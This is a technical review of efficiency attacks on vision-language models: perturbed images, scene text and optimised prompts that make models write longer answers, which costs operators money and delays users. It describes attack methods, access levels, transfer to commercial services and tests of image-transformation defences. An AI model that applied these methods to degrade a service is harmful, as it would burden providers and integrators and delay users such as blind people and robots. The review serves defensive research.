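# Defences against efficiency attacks on vision-language models, and the gap in the black-box setting

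## How can an image make a vision-language model slow and expensive?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes a text answer. People use VLMs to caption photographs, extract figures from charts and documents, and describe scenes to people who cannot see them. The model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the length of the answer is not fixed in advance. An efficiency attack exploits this with an input, usually an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, that makes the model write far more than the task needs. The extra tokens use up the operator's time, energy and computing capacity.

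Papers also call efficiency attacks energy-latency, resource-consumption or resource-exhaustion attacks. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on "extended, excessive, or uncontrolled generation". Flooding a server with ordinary requests is a different problem with older remedies.

### From the image to the end of the answer

An image encoder first cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, then converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the prompt's tokens. The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) profiled models including InternVL3, which resizes every image and always produces 265 visual tokens, and Qwen2-VL, which produces 73 for an image of 224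 by 224 pixels and 1,033 for one of 896 by 896.

In the next stage, called prefill, the language model processes the visual tokens and the prompt together in one parallel pass. It stores intermediate results for each token in graphics-processor (GPU) memory, in what is called the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole input at every later step.

The model then decodes, generating the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it reads all its weights and the cache from memory, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, selects one, and adds that token's results to the cache. Decoding stops when the model selects the EOS token or when the answer reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the service allows per answer. An image that lowers the EOS token's probability therefore tends to lengthen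 the answer.

Operators usually cannot set the cap on answer length tightly enough to stop these attacks, because legitimate answers vary so much in length. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives two captions from the same public dataset, one of five words and one of 43, and notes that operators commonly set the cap high enough to avoid cutting answers off.

A long answer takes up memory as well as time. The cache grows by the same amount with every token, depending on the number of layers in the model, their width and the precision of the stored numbers. In *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Ji and colleagues write that twenty images take up more than 40,000 tokens and 13 gigabytes of cache in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. That is about a third of a megabyte per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would add about a third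 of a gigabyte. The server normally cannot give that memory to another request until the answer ends.

### What one request costs

A simple formula covers most of what follows:

request time = prefill time + number of output tokens × time per output token

Prefill time here includes encoding the image. Engineers who run such services track nearly the same quantities, which they call time to first token and time per output token. The first is the time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer, and the second is the average time for each token after that.

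Suppose, with invented numbers, that prefill takes 0.5 seconds on some server and each output token takes 20 milliseconds. A user uploads a photograph and gets a description of 100 tokens, which takes 0.5 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.5 seconds. An attacker uploads what looks like the same photograph, and the model generates 1,000 tokens. Prefill still takes 0.5 seconds, but the whole request takes 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.5 seconds.

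The formula treats the time per token as constant, but later tokens take slightly longer than earlier ones. Each step has to read the weights and the current cache from memory, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of decoding, and the cache grows with every token. The error is small for a single answer. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model occupy 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an extra third of a gigabyte of cache lengthens a step by roughly 0.2 per cent. The error matters more when the server decodes many requests together, because at each step it reads the weights once for all of them but must read a separate cache for each.

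Measurements support the emphasis on output. Zhan and colleagues fitted a linear model of this kind to five small VLMs, of one to four billion parameters, on a laptop GPU. Each input token added 0.14 to 0.74 milliseconds, and each output token added 3.14 to 12.46 milliseconds. Within each VLM, an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. This is because the GPU reads the weights once for all the input tokens during prefill, but reads them again for every token it produces during decoding.

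The same study, which involved no attacker, also measured how an image's content affects running time. On a small embedded computer, at fixed resolutions, InternVL3-1B needed 1.8 to 1.9 seconds for prefill whatever the picture showed. Decoding took an average of 13.4 seconds for scenes with three to five objects and 19.3 seconds for scenes with eleven or more, because the model described the busier scenes at greater length. Content therefore affected running time only through the length of the answer. An adversarial perturbation, which changes an image's pixel values but not its dimensions, could slow the model in the same way.

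Zhan and colleagues ran one request at a time and left open whether decoding would dominate on a busy server. *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can. The researchers gave encoding, prefill and decoding a GPU each and replayed conversations between real users and VLMs. With Qwen3-VL at four requests per second, the encoding GPU was busy 6.7 per cent of the time, the prefill GPU 21.3 per cent, and the decoding GPU almost all the time.

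Processing the input can also take a lot of time and energy, though. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B at the highest resolution that Zhan and colleagues tried, prefill used slightly more energy than decoding. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, timed a text model on inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and found that prefill time has one part that grows in proportion to input length and another that grows with its square. An attacker could try to exploit this with very large images, but a service can check an input's size and reject it before running the model. The service can't measure an answer's length until the model has generated it.

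### The amplification factor

The amplification factor is the resource use of the attacked request divided by that of the same request with the clean input. Researchers usually report it for output length, latency (the time a request takes) and energy. In the invented example, the length factor is 10 and the latency factor is 20.5 / 2.5 = 8.2. The latency factor is lower because both requests include the same half second of prefill.

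The slowdown factor depends on the length of the clean answer as much as on the attack. If the clean description had been only ten tokens long, it would have taken 0.7 seconds, and the same 20.5-second attacked request would have given a factor of 29. The cap on output tokens also limits the factor. With a cap of 500 tokens, the attacked request in the original example takes at most 10.5 seconds, a factor of 4.2. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results that should be read with both effects in mind: more than 36 times the latency on BLIP-2 and 4.6 times on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under the same cap of 512 tokens. BLIP-2 is an older model that tends to answer in short captions, which may explain some of the gap.

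Papers also report increases in different ways. Wang and colleagues give percentage increases, so their highest figure for length, 128.47 per cent, means 2.28 times the original length. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, give multiples, 7.87 and 8.56 on two datasets. Length can be measured in tokens or words. Ni and colleagues count words, which are easier to interpret but can miss some of the model's computation, since an answer may contain special tokens that the user never sees.

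Energy is the hardest of the measures to determine accurately. It is power added up over time, and most researchers read the power from the sensor built into NVIDIA's GPUs, through a software library called NVML or a tool based on it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested that sensor on more than 70 GPUs and checked it against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre GPUs, it samples power during only 25 per cent of the running time. Its error is about 5 per cent of the reading, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives it as 5 watts. The sensor also updates only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), so a half-second request yields perhaps five readings.

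Careful measurement avoids some of these problems. Sun and colleagues recorded the power of all their GPUs once a second over runs of ten minutes or more, summed the readings, and divided by the number of completed requests, so their figure includes the energy GPUs used while waiting. Ni and colleagues took a single power reading at the end of each answer, averaged it over three repeats, and multiplied by the average latency. They call the result a proxy and use it only for comparisons under identical conditions. That use is fair, but the proxy is not independent evidence. Zhan and colleagues found that a given model's average power on a given device varied by less than 5 per cent across images, resolutions and prompts. Where that holds, an energy factor computed from latency mostly repeats the latency factor.

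Outsiders cannot directly measure the power a commercial service uses. Krupp and colleagues look for a local machine whose response times behave like the service's and use that machine's power consumption as an estimate. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) multiplies response time by the assumed power of the hardware and a factor for data-centre overhead. Neither method can reveal anything about an attacked request beyond how long it took.

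### Who pays

A long answer can harm three parties. The provider runs the model and can change it. The integrator builds a product on the provider's interface, such as a shop's AI assistant that accepts customers' photographs, and cannot inspect the model's internals. Other users share the hardware, so their requests may have to wait.

Who bears the cost of longer answers depends on how the service is priced. Under a flat rate, the attacker pays the same fee however long the answers are, and the provider absorbs the extra cost. The provider also absorbs the cost of a free allowance, and if the allowance limits requests but not tokens, the attacker can make every request run to the output cap. Metered services charge by the token, and Ni and colleagues concede that on a fully metered service their attack may mainly raise the attacker's own bill.

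That concession holds only where the attacker pays the bill. An integrator typically pays the provider by the token and charges its own customers a flat price or nothing. Someone who uploads a hostile image to the integrator's assistant therefore increases the integrator's bill, and the provider earns money from the extra tokens. The integrator then has the strongest reason to want a defence but the least access to the model to build one.

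*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a cross-domain survey, points out that slowing a model by the same factor can be harmless in one setting and catastrophic in another. An extra eighteen seconds is a nuisance in an overnight job that captions an archive, but a hazard to a blind person waiting to hear what is in front of them.

### What the attacker can see

To find an image that works, an attacker needs some signal about how close a candidate has come. Four levels of access recur in the literature:

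| Access | What the attacker works with |
|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and gradients of the target model |
| Logit-access | The target's answers and its token probabilities, without the weights |
| Response-only | The target's finished answers and nothing else |
| Transfer | Another model, on which the attacker builds the image before submitting it unchanged to the target |

Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, including the probability of the EOS token. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. An attacker can then use full knowledge of the weights to build an image and send it to a company that serves the same model, even if the company's interface returns only text.

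Several of these rows are labelled "black-box", but papers define the term differently. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reserves it for attackers who can only send queries, and classes access to logits as "gray-box". Wang and colleagues call their attack black-box although it uses logits, arguing that most large commercial providers return them. That is too broad as a general rule. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting token probabilities for ordinary answers but an empty list after switching on structured output, and noted that reasoning output does not support them. One user's report is weak evidence, but it fits the view that logit access varies with the service and its settings. Attacks are also possible when providers withhold the probabilities. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes one that uses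 only the length of the finished answer as its signal and lengthened answers on three commercial interfaces, with at most 500 queries to each.

### Two meanings of "black-box defence"

Wang and colleagues end their paper by hoping for defences against efficiency attacks, "particularly in the black-box setting". That phrase can mean two things, each of which requires different work.

"Black-box" can describe the attacker, in which case a defence is black-box if it protects against people who cannot see inside the model, whatever the defender can see. For example, a provider might watch the model's internal signals during decoding and halt suspicious answers. This is a black-box defence in this sense if it stops response-only, logit-access or transfer attacks.

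"Black-box" can also describe the defender, whose defence must then work without the model's weights, gradients or internal signals. An integrator who sees only the model's answers can still compress an image before forwarding it, ask for a lower output cap or limit how many images a customer sends. The attacker may know much more if the model behind the interface is open-weight.

Both count as black-box defences here, but a result for one does not carry over to the other. The shop with the photo assistant cannot use a detector that needs the model's internal signals, even if the detector performs well against attackers who see only the model's responses. The shop can compress images itself, which may work against an attacker who did not expect compression but fail against one who built the image to survive it.

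## Which attacks must a defence withstand, and what access do they need?

Efficiency attacks all make a request use more compute, but they change the answer in different ways. Some make the model repeat a phrase until it reaches the output cap. Others make it write a long description that reads almost normally, or add tokens that the user never sees. A monitor that checks for repetition will miss the long description, and one that checks only the displayed text will miss the hidden tokens. It is therefore most useful for a defender to sort the attacks by how they change the answer.

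This line of research began with sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021. Gao and colleagues explain that these examples raise energy use by increasing the activity inside a network.

### Delayed endings

NICGSlowDown (Chen et al., 2022) is a white-box attack that exploits small image-captioning models' reliance on the EOS token to stop. It alters an image so that both the EOS token and the words of the original caption become less likely. It targets the words too because each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that starts writing the original caption tends to stop in the same place.

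NICGSlowDown targets particular words, which works best on a model that gives the same caption every time. VLMs usually choose tokens partly at random, so their answers to one image vary, and Gao and colleagues argue that this makes NICGSlowDown a poor fit for them. Their white-box attack, Verbose Images, lowers the EOS token's probability throughout the answer, makes the model less certain about every token, and increases the variety among the tokens, all without targeting particular words.

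Gao and colleagues tried Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown on four open models with an output cap of 512 tokens, using photographs from the public datasets MS-COCO and ImageNet. On MS-COCO, Verbose Images lengthened the average caption from 10 tokens to 319 on BLIP, from 9 to 227 on BLIP-2, from 45 to 321 on MiniGPT-4, and from 64 to 140 on InstructBLIP. The headline factor of 7.87 is the average attacked length across all four models divided by the average clean length. The factor for individual models ranges from 2.2 on InstructBLIP to 32 on BLIP. The same calculation across the four models gives 4.8 for NICGSlowDown. Verbose Images also works on tasks other than captioning, and lengthened BLIP-2's answers to questions about pictures from 6 tokens to 272.

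The long answers often name objects that are not in the picture. On BLIP, such objects made up 11 per cent of those named in clean answers and 80 per cent of those named under attack. The attack did not work on every image, however. Attacked answers tended to be either long or short, and in some of the short ones the model apologised for being unable to describe the image.

VLMInferSlow, an attack by Wang and colleagues, exploits the same weakness with only logit access. They tested it on four older models: Flamingo, BLIP, GIT and Florence. Across the four, it lengthened answers by an average of 82 per cent on MS-COCO and 77 per cent on ImageNet. The largest increase was 128.47 per cent, on Flamingo.

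VLMInferSlow's headline figures are far lower than those of Verbose Images, but the gap narrowed on the models where Wang and colleagues tested both. On MS-COCO, Verbose Images, with full access to the weights, lengthened answers by 20 to 125 per cent. VLMInferSlow, without that access, did better on Flamingo and Florence and worse on BLIP and GIT.

Ordinary image damage can also change the length of a caption. Wang and colleagues found that random noise shortened GIT's captions by 18 per cent on MS-COCO and lengthened them by 43 per cent on ImageNet. JPEG compression lengthened BLIP's captions by about 30 per cent. VLMInferSlow's effect on GIT is much larger, at 76 and 94 per cent, but an alarm that flags every answer at least 50 per cent longer than usual would also flag some images with ordinary damage.

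### Repetitive loops

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *LingoLoop Attack* that a model is much more likely to produce the EOS token after punctuation than after, say, an adjective. Their white-box attack concentrates on the places where an answer would naturally end. It also pushes the model into repeating itself by reducing the variety of its hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes each next token.

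A model caught in a loop has no natural stopping point. When Fu and colleagues relaxed the output limits, attacked images produced up to 367 times as many tokens as clean ones. A normal output cap would prevent an increase that large. Ni and colleagues repeated the attack with a cap of 512 tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average answer to MS-COCO images rose from 82 tokens to 502, while latency rose from 3.2 to 18.8 seconds. On InstructBLIP, latency rose from 3.6 to 34.2 seconds. The 367-fold increase shows how long a loop can persist, but the capped results are a better guide to the load one request would create.

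Loops are the easiest symptom to see, since anyone who receives the answer can check it for repeated text. A provider may also be able to detect them from the model's hidden states. Fu and colleagues mixed loop-inducing images into batches of 20 and found that, as the share of these images grew, the hidden states became smaller and less varied while the answers became longer and more repetitive. This correlation across batches suggests that loops affect the hidden states, but it doesn't test whether a detector could use that effect.

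RE-CITE (2025) is another attack that induces repetition, according to *ChronoPatch*.

### Tokens the user does not see

Hidden Tail (2026) exploits special tokens, such as the EOS token, which an interface normally removes before displaying the answer. Ni and colleagues describe an altered image that makes the model continue its answer with text that can include these tokens. The user may see an ordinary description and notice only that the request took a long time.

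A filter that checks the displayed text for length or repetition could therefore miss the attack. The provider can count every token the model generates. An integrator can compare the billed token count with the length of the text received, provided the service includes special tokens in its usage figures.

The size of the threat is less clear. Ni and colleagues found that Hidden Tail had a comparatively weak effect under the same conditions as their other tests, which allowed only faint changes to the image. They caution that the original evaluation used different conditions. Even a weak version would evade a monitor that checks only the text the user sees.

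### Long answers without loops

Ni and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack could make a model use a lot of compute without trapping it in a loop. Their method, joint pixel-prompt optimisation (JPPO), makes a faint change to the image and supplies the text prompt, which can be up to 200 words long. To build the pair, the attacker needs white-box access to a model, but not necessarily the target model.

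On five open models with a cap of 512 tokens, JPPO multiplied latency by at least 4.08. A long prompt alone does not explain this, because a neutral descriptive instruction of 200 words with the unaltered images multiplied latency by at most 2.4.

An answer counted as containing a loop if a block of at least 16 tokens appeared three times in a row or a block of at least 32 appeared twice. By that definition, at most 1.9 per cent of answers from any model contained a loop, and three of the five models produced none, so a detector for exact repetition would flag almost none of these answers.

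The answers were still worse than clean ones. Ni and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score each answer against the original image and request. Usefulness fell from 4.05 for clean answers to 3.38 under JPPO and 2.91 under Verbose Images. Redundancy rose from 1.43 to 3.32 and 4.08, respectively. These scores come from one model, but they suggest that JPPO's answers restate the same points in different words. A person might find such an answer tedious without suspecting an attack.

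The optimised prompt accounts for much of the attack's effect. On BLIP-2, the optimised prompt with an unaltered image raised estimated energy use by a factor of about 20, the altered image with the normal prompt by 11, and the two together by 34.5. On Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding factors were 3.4, 3.9 and 5.8. A defence that cleans only the image would therefore leave a substantial attack in place. However, JPPO does not apply to a product that accepts photographs but writes the prompt itself.

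### Reasoning set off by text in the scene

Some VLMs generate reasoning before answering or choosing an action. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns an attack on robots controlled by such models. *ChronoPatch* describes the attack as using text in the scene to trigger excessive reasoning. The weakness is that a VLM can read words in a picture and treat them as something it must reason about.

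Someone without an account on the service could in principle attack a robot by placing the text in view of its camera. Compression or blur may destroy a faint pattern of altered pixels, but neither is likely to remove words large enough for the robot to read. A defence that removed all readable text would also stop the robot from reading signs, making it less useful.

The only symptom of an attack may be a delay. If the interface hides the reasoning, the user sees a short and possibly correct answer that arrives late. Even a correct answer is harmful if it arrives too late for a robot to react to a moving object.

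### Overthinking and unbounded drift

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* divides excessive generation into overthinking and unbounded drift. In overthinking, the output stays connected to the task and eventually ends, but the model uses far more tokens than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the output stops progressing towards an ending and continues until something outside the model, usually the output cap, cuts it off.

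Detecting drift and detecting overthinking require different evidence. Drift is often visible in the text, and stopping it early loses little of value. An overthinking model may behave exactly as it would on a hard question, so a monitor has to judge whether the question needed that much work. Cutting the answer off may also remove the conclusion the user was waiting for.

LingoLoop is a clear case of drift, and the scene-text attack on robots is closer to overthinking. JPPO is harder to place. In the main tests by Ni and colleagues, the models chose tokens partly at random, and only 5.6 per cent of answers reached the cap. In a separate test with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, Qwen2.5-VL's answers to MS-COCO images averaged 511 tokens under a cap of 512, so nearly all of them must have reached the cap or come very close to it. Whether answers end by themselves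 under the same attack can therefore depend on the test settings, and a lack of repetition does not show that an answer was about to finish.

### Attacks that need only the finished answer

Most of the attacks above need the weights of some model, and VLMInferSlow needs token probabilities. *ChronoPatch* needs neither. The attacker places patches over no more than 5 per cent of an image and uses the length of the returned answer to judge which patches work. Unlike a faint change spread over the whole picture, the patches may be visible to someone who looks closely.

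The researchers tested four open models. On MS-COCO, the increase in latency ranged from 47 per cent on LLaVA-v1.5 to 293 per cent on InternVL3. Energy use rose by 41 to 250 per cent.

The largest increase in length was 320 per cent, for InternVL3. Its attacked answers averaged 1,022 tokens under a cap of 1,024, so the cap left almost no room for a larger increase. The paper gives the smallest increase as 48 per cent, for BLIP, but the average lengths in the same table imply about 32 per cent.

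When an attack selects only for length, how the answers grow longer depends on the model. The researchers measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in an answer that duplicate others in it. This share rose from 8 to 66 per cent on InternVL3 and from 0.4 to 30 per cent on Qwen3-VL. On BLIP and LLaVA it stayed below 3 per cent, although their answers also became longer. A repetition detector tuned on InternVL3 could therefore work well on that model but fail against the same attack on LLaVA. The models ran with greedy decoding and no controls on repetition, which probably made loops more common than in a typical service.

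Larger models were affected too, but less strongly. In the Qwen3-VL family, the final increase in length was 183 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter model and 110 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, and the larger models took more queries to attack.

*ChronoPatch* also outperformed the white-box Verbose Images in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. But the comparison confined both attacks to the same small part of the image, whereas Gao and colleagues had allowed a faint change to every pixel, so the result does not show that an attacker gains by knowing less about the model. Under the tighter limit, Verbose Images lengthened BLIP's answers on MS-COCO by only 4 per cent. For the same attack on BLIP, Wang and colleagues had measured an increase of 125 per cent, and Gao and colleagues a factor of 32, though the model versions and other settings may also have differed.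 A real attacker can choose whichever limit suits the attack, so a defence that stops Verbose Images under the tighter limit may not stop the stronger version.

The tests on commercial services are the most direct evidence that outsiders can lengthen answers from models they cannot inspect. In the *ChronoPatch* experiments, answers became 81.5 per cent longer on ChatGPT-5, 42.4 per cent longer on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6 per cent longer on Claude Sonnet 4.6. User-side latency rose by factors of 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29 respectively.

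On all three services, latency grew by a larger factor than answer length. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers were 1.38 times as long but took 2.29 times as long to arrive. If prefill time and time per token stay the same, latency can't grow by a larger factor than length, so something else must have contributed, such as network delays, load on the provider's servers, or computation that the reported token counts leave out. The increases in length are therefore more reliable evidence, and they show a moderate effect, well below what the same attack achieved on InternVL3.

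### Transfer to other models

The early evidence on transfer attacks is mixed. Wang and colleagues used NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images to build images on other models, then submitted them to each of their four targets. Output length changed by anywhere from a 9 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase, and random noise sometimes did at least as well.

Gao and colleagues found much stronger transfer for Verbose Images. Images built on BLIP-2 made MiniGPT-4 write 297 tokens on average, compared with 45 for clean images and 321 for images built on MiniGPT-4 itself. Images built on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 made BLIP-2 write about 140 tokens, compared with 9 for clean images. But images built on BLIP-2 raised BLIP's average only from 10 tokens to 14.5. (Two higher figures for transfer to BLIP look like misprints, because they nearly repeat the clean results of the models on which the images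 were built.)

Much of the difference may come from how similar the models are. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have similar designs, and the last two use the same language model, Vicuna-7B. Wang and colleagues' four models have less in common. If so, a provider whose VLM reuses a popular open image encoder or language model is more exposed than one whose model shares no parts with open models.

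JPPO transfers more consistently between open models. Ni and colleagues tested inputs built on each of their five models against the other four, on two datasets. Latency rose in all 40 cases, by a factor of 1.79 to 13.38, with an average of 4.12. The transferred inputs added about half as much latency as inputs built on the target itself. The prompt may explain some of this transfer, since one model can read ordinary text as easily as another, whereas the effect of altered pixels depends more on the particular image encoder.

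The effect was much smaller on two external services. Ni and colleagues sent 500 pairs of clean and attacked requests to each. The attack made the median answer 1.07 times as long on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 1.12 times as long on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. However, the attacked answer was more than 1.2 times as long as the clean one in 18.8 per cent of pairs on Gemini and 24.2 per cent on Qwen. An attacker could keep the inputs that worked and discard the others.

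Both sets of tests on external services included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its answers grew by 42.4 per cent when the attacker could adapt the image to its responses, and by a median of 7 per cent when the attacker submitted inputs built elsewhere. The ratio between these figures means little because the attacks and the ways of summarising the results differ, but the figures suggest that access to the target's answers helps an attacker considerably. The low figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B also offers its operators only limited reassurance, because attackers can use its public weights.

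### The attacks side by side

The costs below come from different models, caps and limits on the image, so they do not rank the attacks.

| Attack | Access | Visible symptom | Measured cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICGSlowDown | White-box | Long text that no longer matches the picture | 4.8 times the length on MS-COCO, across four models | Gao and colleagues |
| Verbose Images | White-box | Long text naming objects that are not there | 7.87 and 8.56 times the length on two datasets | Gao and colleagues |
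| VLMInferSlow | Logit-access | Longer and less accurate captions | Length up 47 to 128 per cent | Wang and colleagues |
| LingoLoop | White-box | Repetition up to the output cap | Up to 367 times the tokens with output limits relaxed | Fu and colleagues |
| Hidden Tail | White-box | Possibly only a delay, if the extra tokens are invisible | Comparatively weak with faint image changes | Ni and colleagues |
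| JPPO | White-box | Long, redundant text with almost no exact loops | At least 4.08 times the latency on five open models | Ni and colleagues |
| JPPO, submitted to other models | Transfer | Longer text | 4.12 times the latency on average between open models; median length 1.07 and 1.12 times on two external services | Ni and colleagues |
| ChronoPatch | Response-only | Heavy repetition on some models, little on others | Latency up 47 to 293 per cent on four open models; answers 37.6 to 81.5 per cent longer on three commercial services | *ChronoPatch* |

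## Can the attack be removed before the model starts to answer?

An adversarial image depends on particular pixel values, so a defender can change those values before the model reads the image or retrain the model to be less sensitive to them. Either defence, if it works, avoids all the extra computation of a long answer because it acts before decoding begins. However, both affect every request, and most requests are clean, so even a small loss of speed or quality adds up.

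### Changing the image

Engineers call a change of this kind an input transformation. JPEG compression is the most familiar example. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely or drops them. Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine, irregular detail, so compression removes some of the perturbation. It also removes real detail, and at low quality settings flat areas turn blocky and small print becomes hard to read.

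Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This cancels changes that alternate from one pixel to the next, but it softens every edge. A median filter takes the middle value of the neighbourhood instead, which removes isolated odd pixels and keeps edges sharper, though it can erase very thin lines. Random resizing and padding changes the picture's size by an unpredictable amount and adds a border, so the altered pixels fall in different places on the image encoder's grid. Objects remain recognisable, but shrinking the picture loses fine detail.

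Quantisation, or reducing the colour depth, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. An ordinary image has 256 levels each for red, green and blue. Five-bit quantisation leaves 32 and 4-bit quantisation leaves 16, which is enough to recognise most scenes, although skies and skin may show bands.

Rounding colour values often fails to erase a faint pattern. Ni and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With 32 levels, neighbouring levels are about 8.2 apart. If the original values are spread evenly between levels, shifting a value by the full 8 changes the level it rounds to about 97 per cent of the time. With 16 levels (four-bit quantisation), the gap is 17 and the level changes only 47 per cent of the time, but the value then jumps by 17, about twice as far as the attacker moved it. Averaged over many pixels, the attacker's shift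 therefore survives rounding, with some noise added. Rounding to 16 levels adds more noise than rounding to 32, so it has a better chance of disrupting the pattern.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested quantisation against VLMInferSlow on one model, Flamingo, with MS-COCO images. The increase in answer length fell only from 128.47 to 124.36 per cent, and the increase in latency from 105.56 to 101.07 per cent. BLEU, which measures caption quality by word overlap with human-written captions, stayed at 0.15, compared with 0.21 for clean images. The paper does not give the colour depth, so the test shows only that one unspecified setting failed on one model.

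The transformations tested in *ChronoPatch* had a larger effect. Without a defence, the attack lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by 110.68 per cent. The increase fell to 67.88 per cent after random resizing and padding, 59.24 per cent after JPEG compression, 56.03 per cent after Gaussian blur and 45.48 per cent after quantisation. Clean answers from this model averaged about 403 tokens on MS-COCO, so even with quantisation the attack would add roughly 180 tokens per answer.

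The starting figure of 110.68 per cent is lower than the paper's main result for the same model, 132.53 per cent. It matches a separate test with patches covering 3 per cent of the image, whereas the main result used 5 per cent. The undefended latency increase in the same comparison, 142.42 per cent, comes from the main result. The transformations reduced the latency increase to between 49.65 and 74.57 per cent, but part of the apparent improvement in one of the two measures may come from comparing different patch sizes. The paper does not report how strong each transformation was or how it affected answer quality.

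The broadest test is by Ni and colleagues, who applied nine defences to four attacks on five models, using two datasets and a cap of 512 tokens. Eight of the defences changed the image and one cleaned the prompt. For each defence, they compared the attacked request with and without it, then averaged the percentage reductions in length, latency and estimated energy. The table gives these averages for seven defences. A negative number means that the defence increased these measures on average.

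| Defence | JPPO | Verbose Images | NICGSlowDown | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Resizing and restoring | 8.7 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| 5-bit quantisation | −2.2 | 6.4 | −1.1 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.5 | 15.6 | 2.7 | 24.5 |
| Median filter | 7.2 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Prompt sanitisation | 5.8 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 20.7 |
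| Average of all nine | 5.02 | 11.69 | 5.71 | 17.47 |

The other two defences were JPEG at quality 75 and 50, which reduced JPPO's cost by 6.8 and 8.6 per cent.

The results for prompt sanitisation reveal a problem with the whole comparison. Sanitisation edits only the text, yet it appears to reduce resource use under the three image-only attacks by 8.3 to 20.7 per cent. Those attacks use each model's ordinary fixed prompt, which should contain almost nothing to clean and is empty for BLIP-2. Perhaps the cleaning accidentally altered some models' prompt templates, or perhaps resource use varies that much between runs. If runs do vary that much, many of the other reductions in the table could be partly noise. Repeating each attack without a defence would have measured this variation.

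The results for individual models are also uneven. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut resource use under JPPO by 9.55 per cent on MiniGPT-4, but harsher compression at quality 50 cut it by only 0.78 per cent. Blur raised it by 9.32 per cent on BLIP-2. The largest reduction for JPPO on any model was 30.5 per cent, on BLIP-2 with 4-bit quantisation. The same percentage reduction in latency on MS-COCO would bring an attacked request down from 19.58 seconds to about 13.6, still more than 30 times the 0.42 seconds of a clean one.

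The tests in all three papers appear to apply the transformation to attack images made without accounting for it, so they do not cover attackers who expect it.

### Why the results differ by attack

Part of the difference comes from how the papers measure success. Ni and colleagues report the reduction in the attacked request's total resource use, whereas the other two papers report the increase that remains over a clean request. By Ni and colleagues' measure, quantisation shortened VLMInferSlow's answers by only 1.8 per cent, while the four transformations shortened ChronoPatch's by 20 to 31 per cent. If the correct figure for ChronoPatch's increase before any defence is 132.53 per cent, that range becomes 28 to 37 per cent.

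Total latency also includes the time a clean request would take, which no defence can remove. On MS-COCO, Qwen2.5-VL took 4.61 seconds for a clean request, 7.28 under NICGSlowDown and 24.03 under JPPO. A perfect defence would therefore cut latency by 37 per cent under NICGSlowDown and by 81 per cent under JPPO. The average reductions in the table are similar for the two attacks, so the defences removed a larger share of what NICGSlowDown added than of what JPPO added.

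JPPO has an advantage against image filters because half of the attack is in the prompt. LingoLoop may be weaker because it depends on the model entering a loop. If a transformation prevents that, the answer can end hundreds of tokens earlier, so a few successes raise the defence's average considerably. The tests don't show how often this happened.

The transformations reduced ChronoPatch's effect more than they reduced that of the faint perturbations. This is harder to explain, because a localised patch ought to survive filtering better. Blur can cancel a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but it mainly softens the edges of a patch many pixels wide. Strong colours also survive rounding and compression better than faint ones.

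The way the attack selects its images may explain this. ChronoPatch keeps the candidates that produce the longest answers, and some of those answers may be long partly because the exact pixel values happen to have that effect. Almost any later change to the image would then shorten them. A second stage makes the patch fainter for as long as the answer stays above a chosen length. The resulting image may be close to the point where the attack fails, so a small disturbance could be enough to stop it. An attacker who skipped this stage would have a more visible patch, but it might better withstand changes to the image.

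These explanations are untested. The experiments also differ in their models, decoding settings and probably the strength of their filters. A fair comparison would apply the same filters to a patch and a faint perturbation on the same model.

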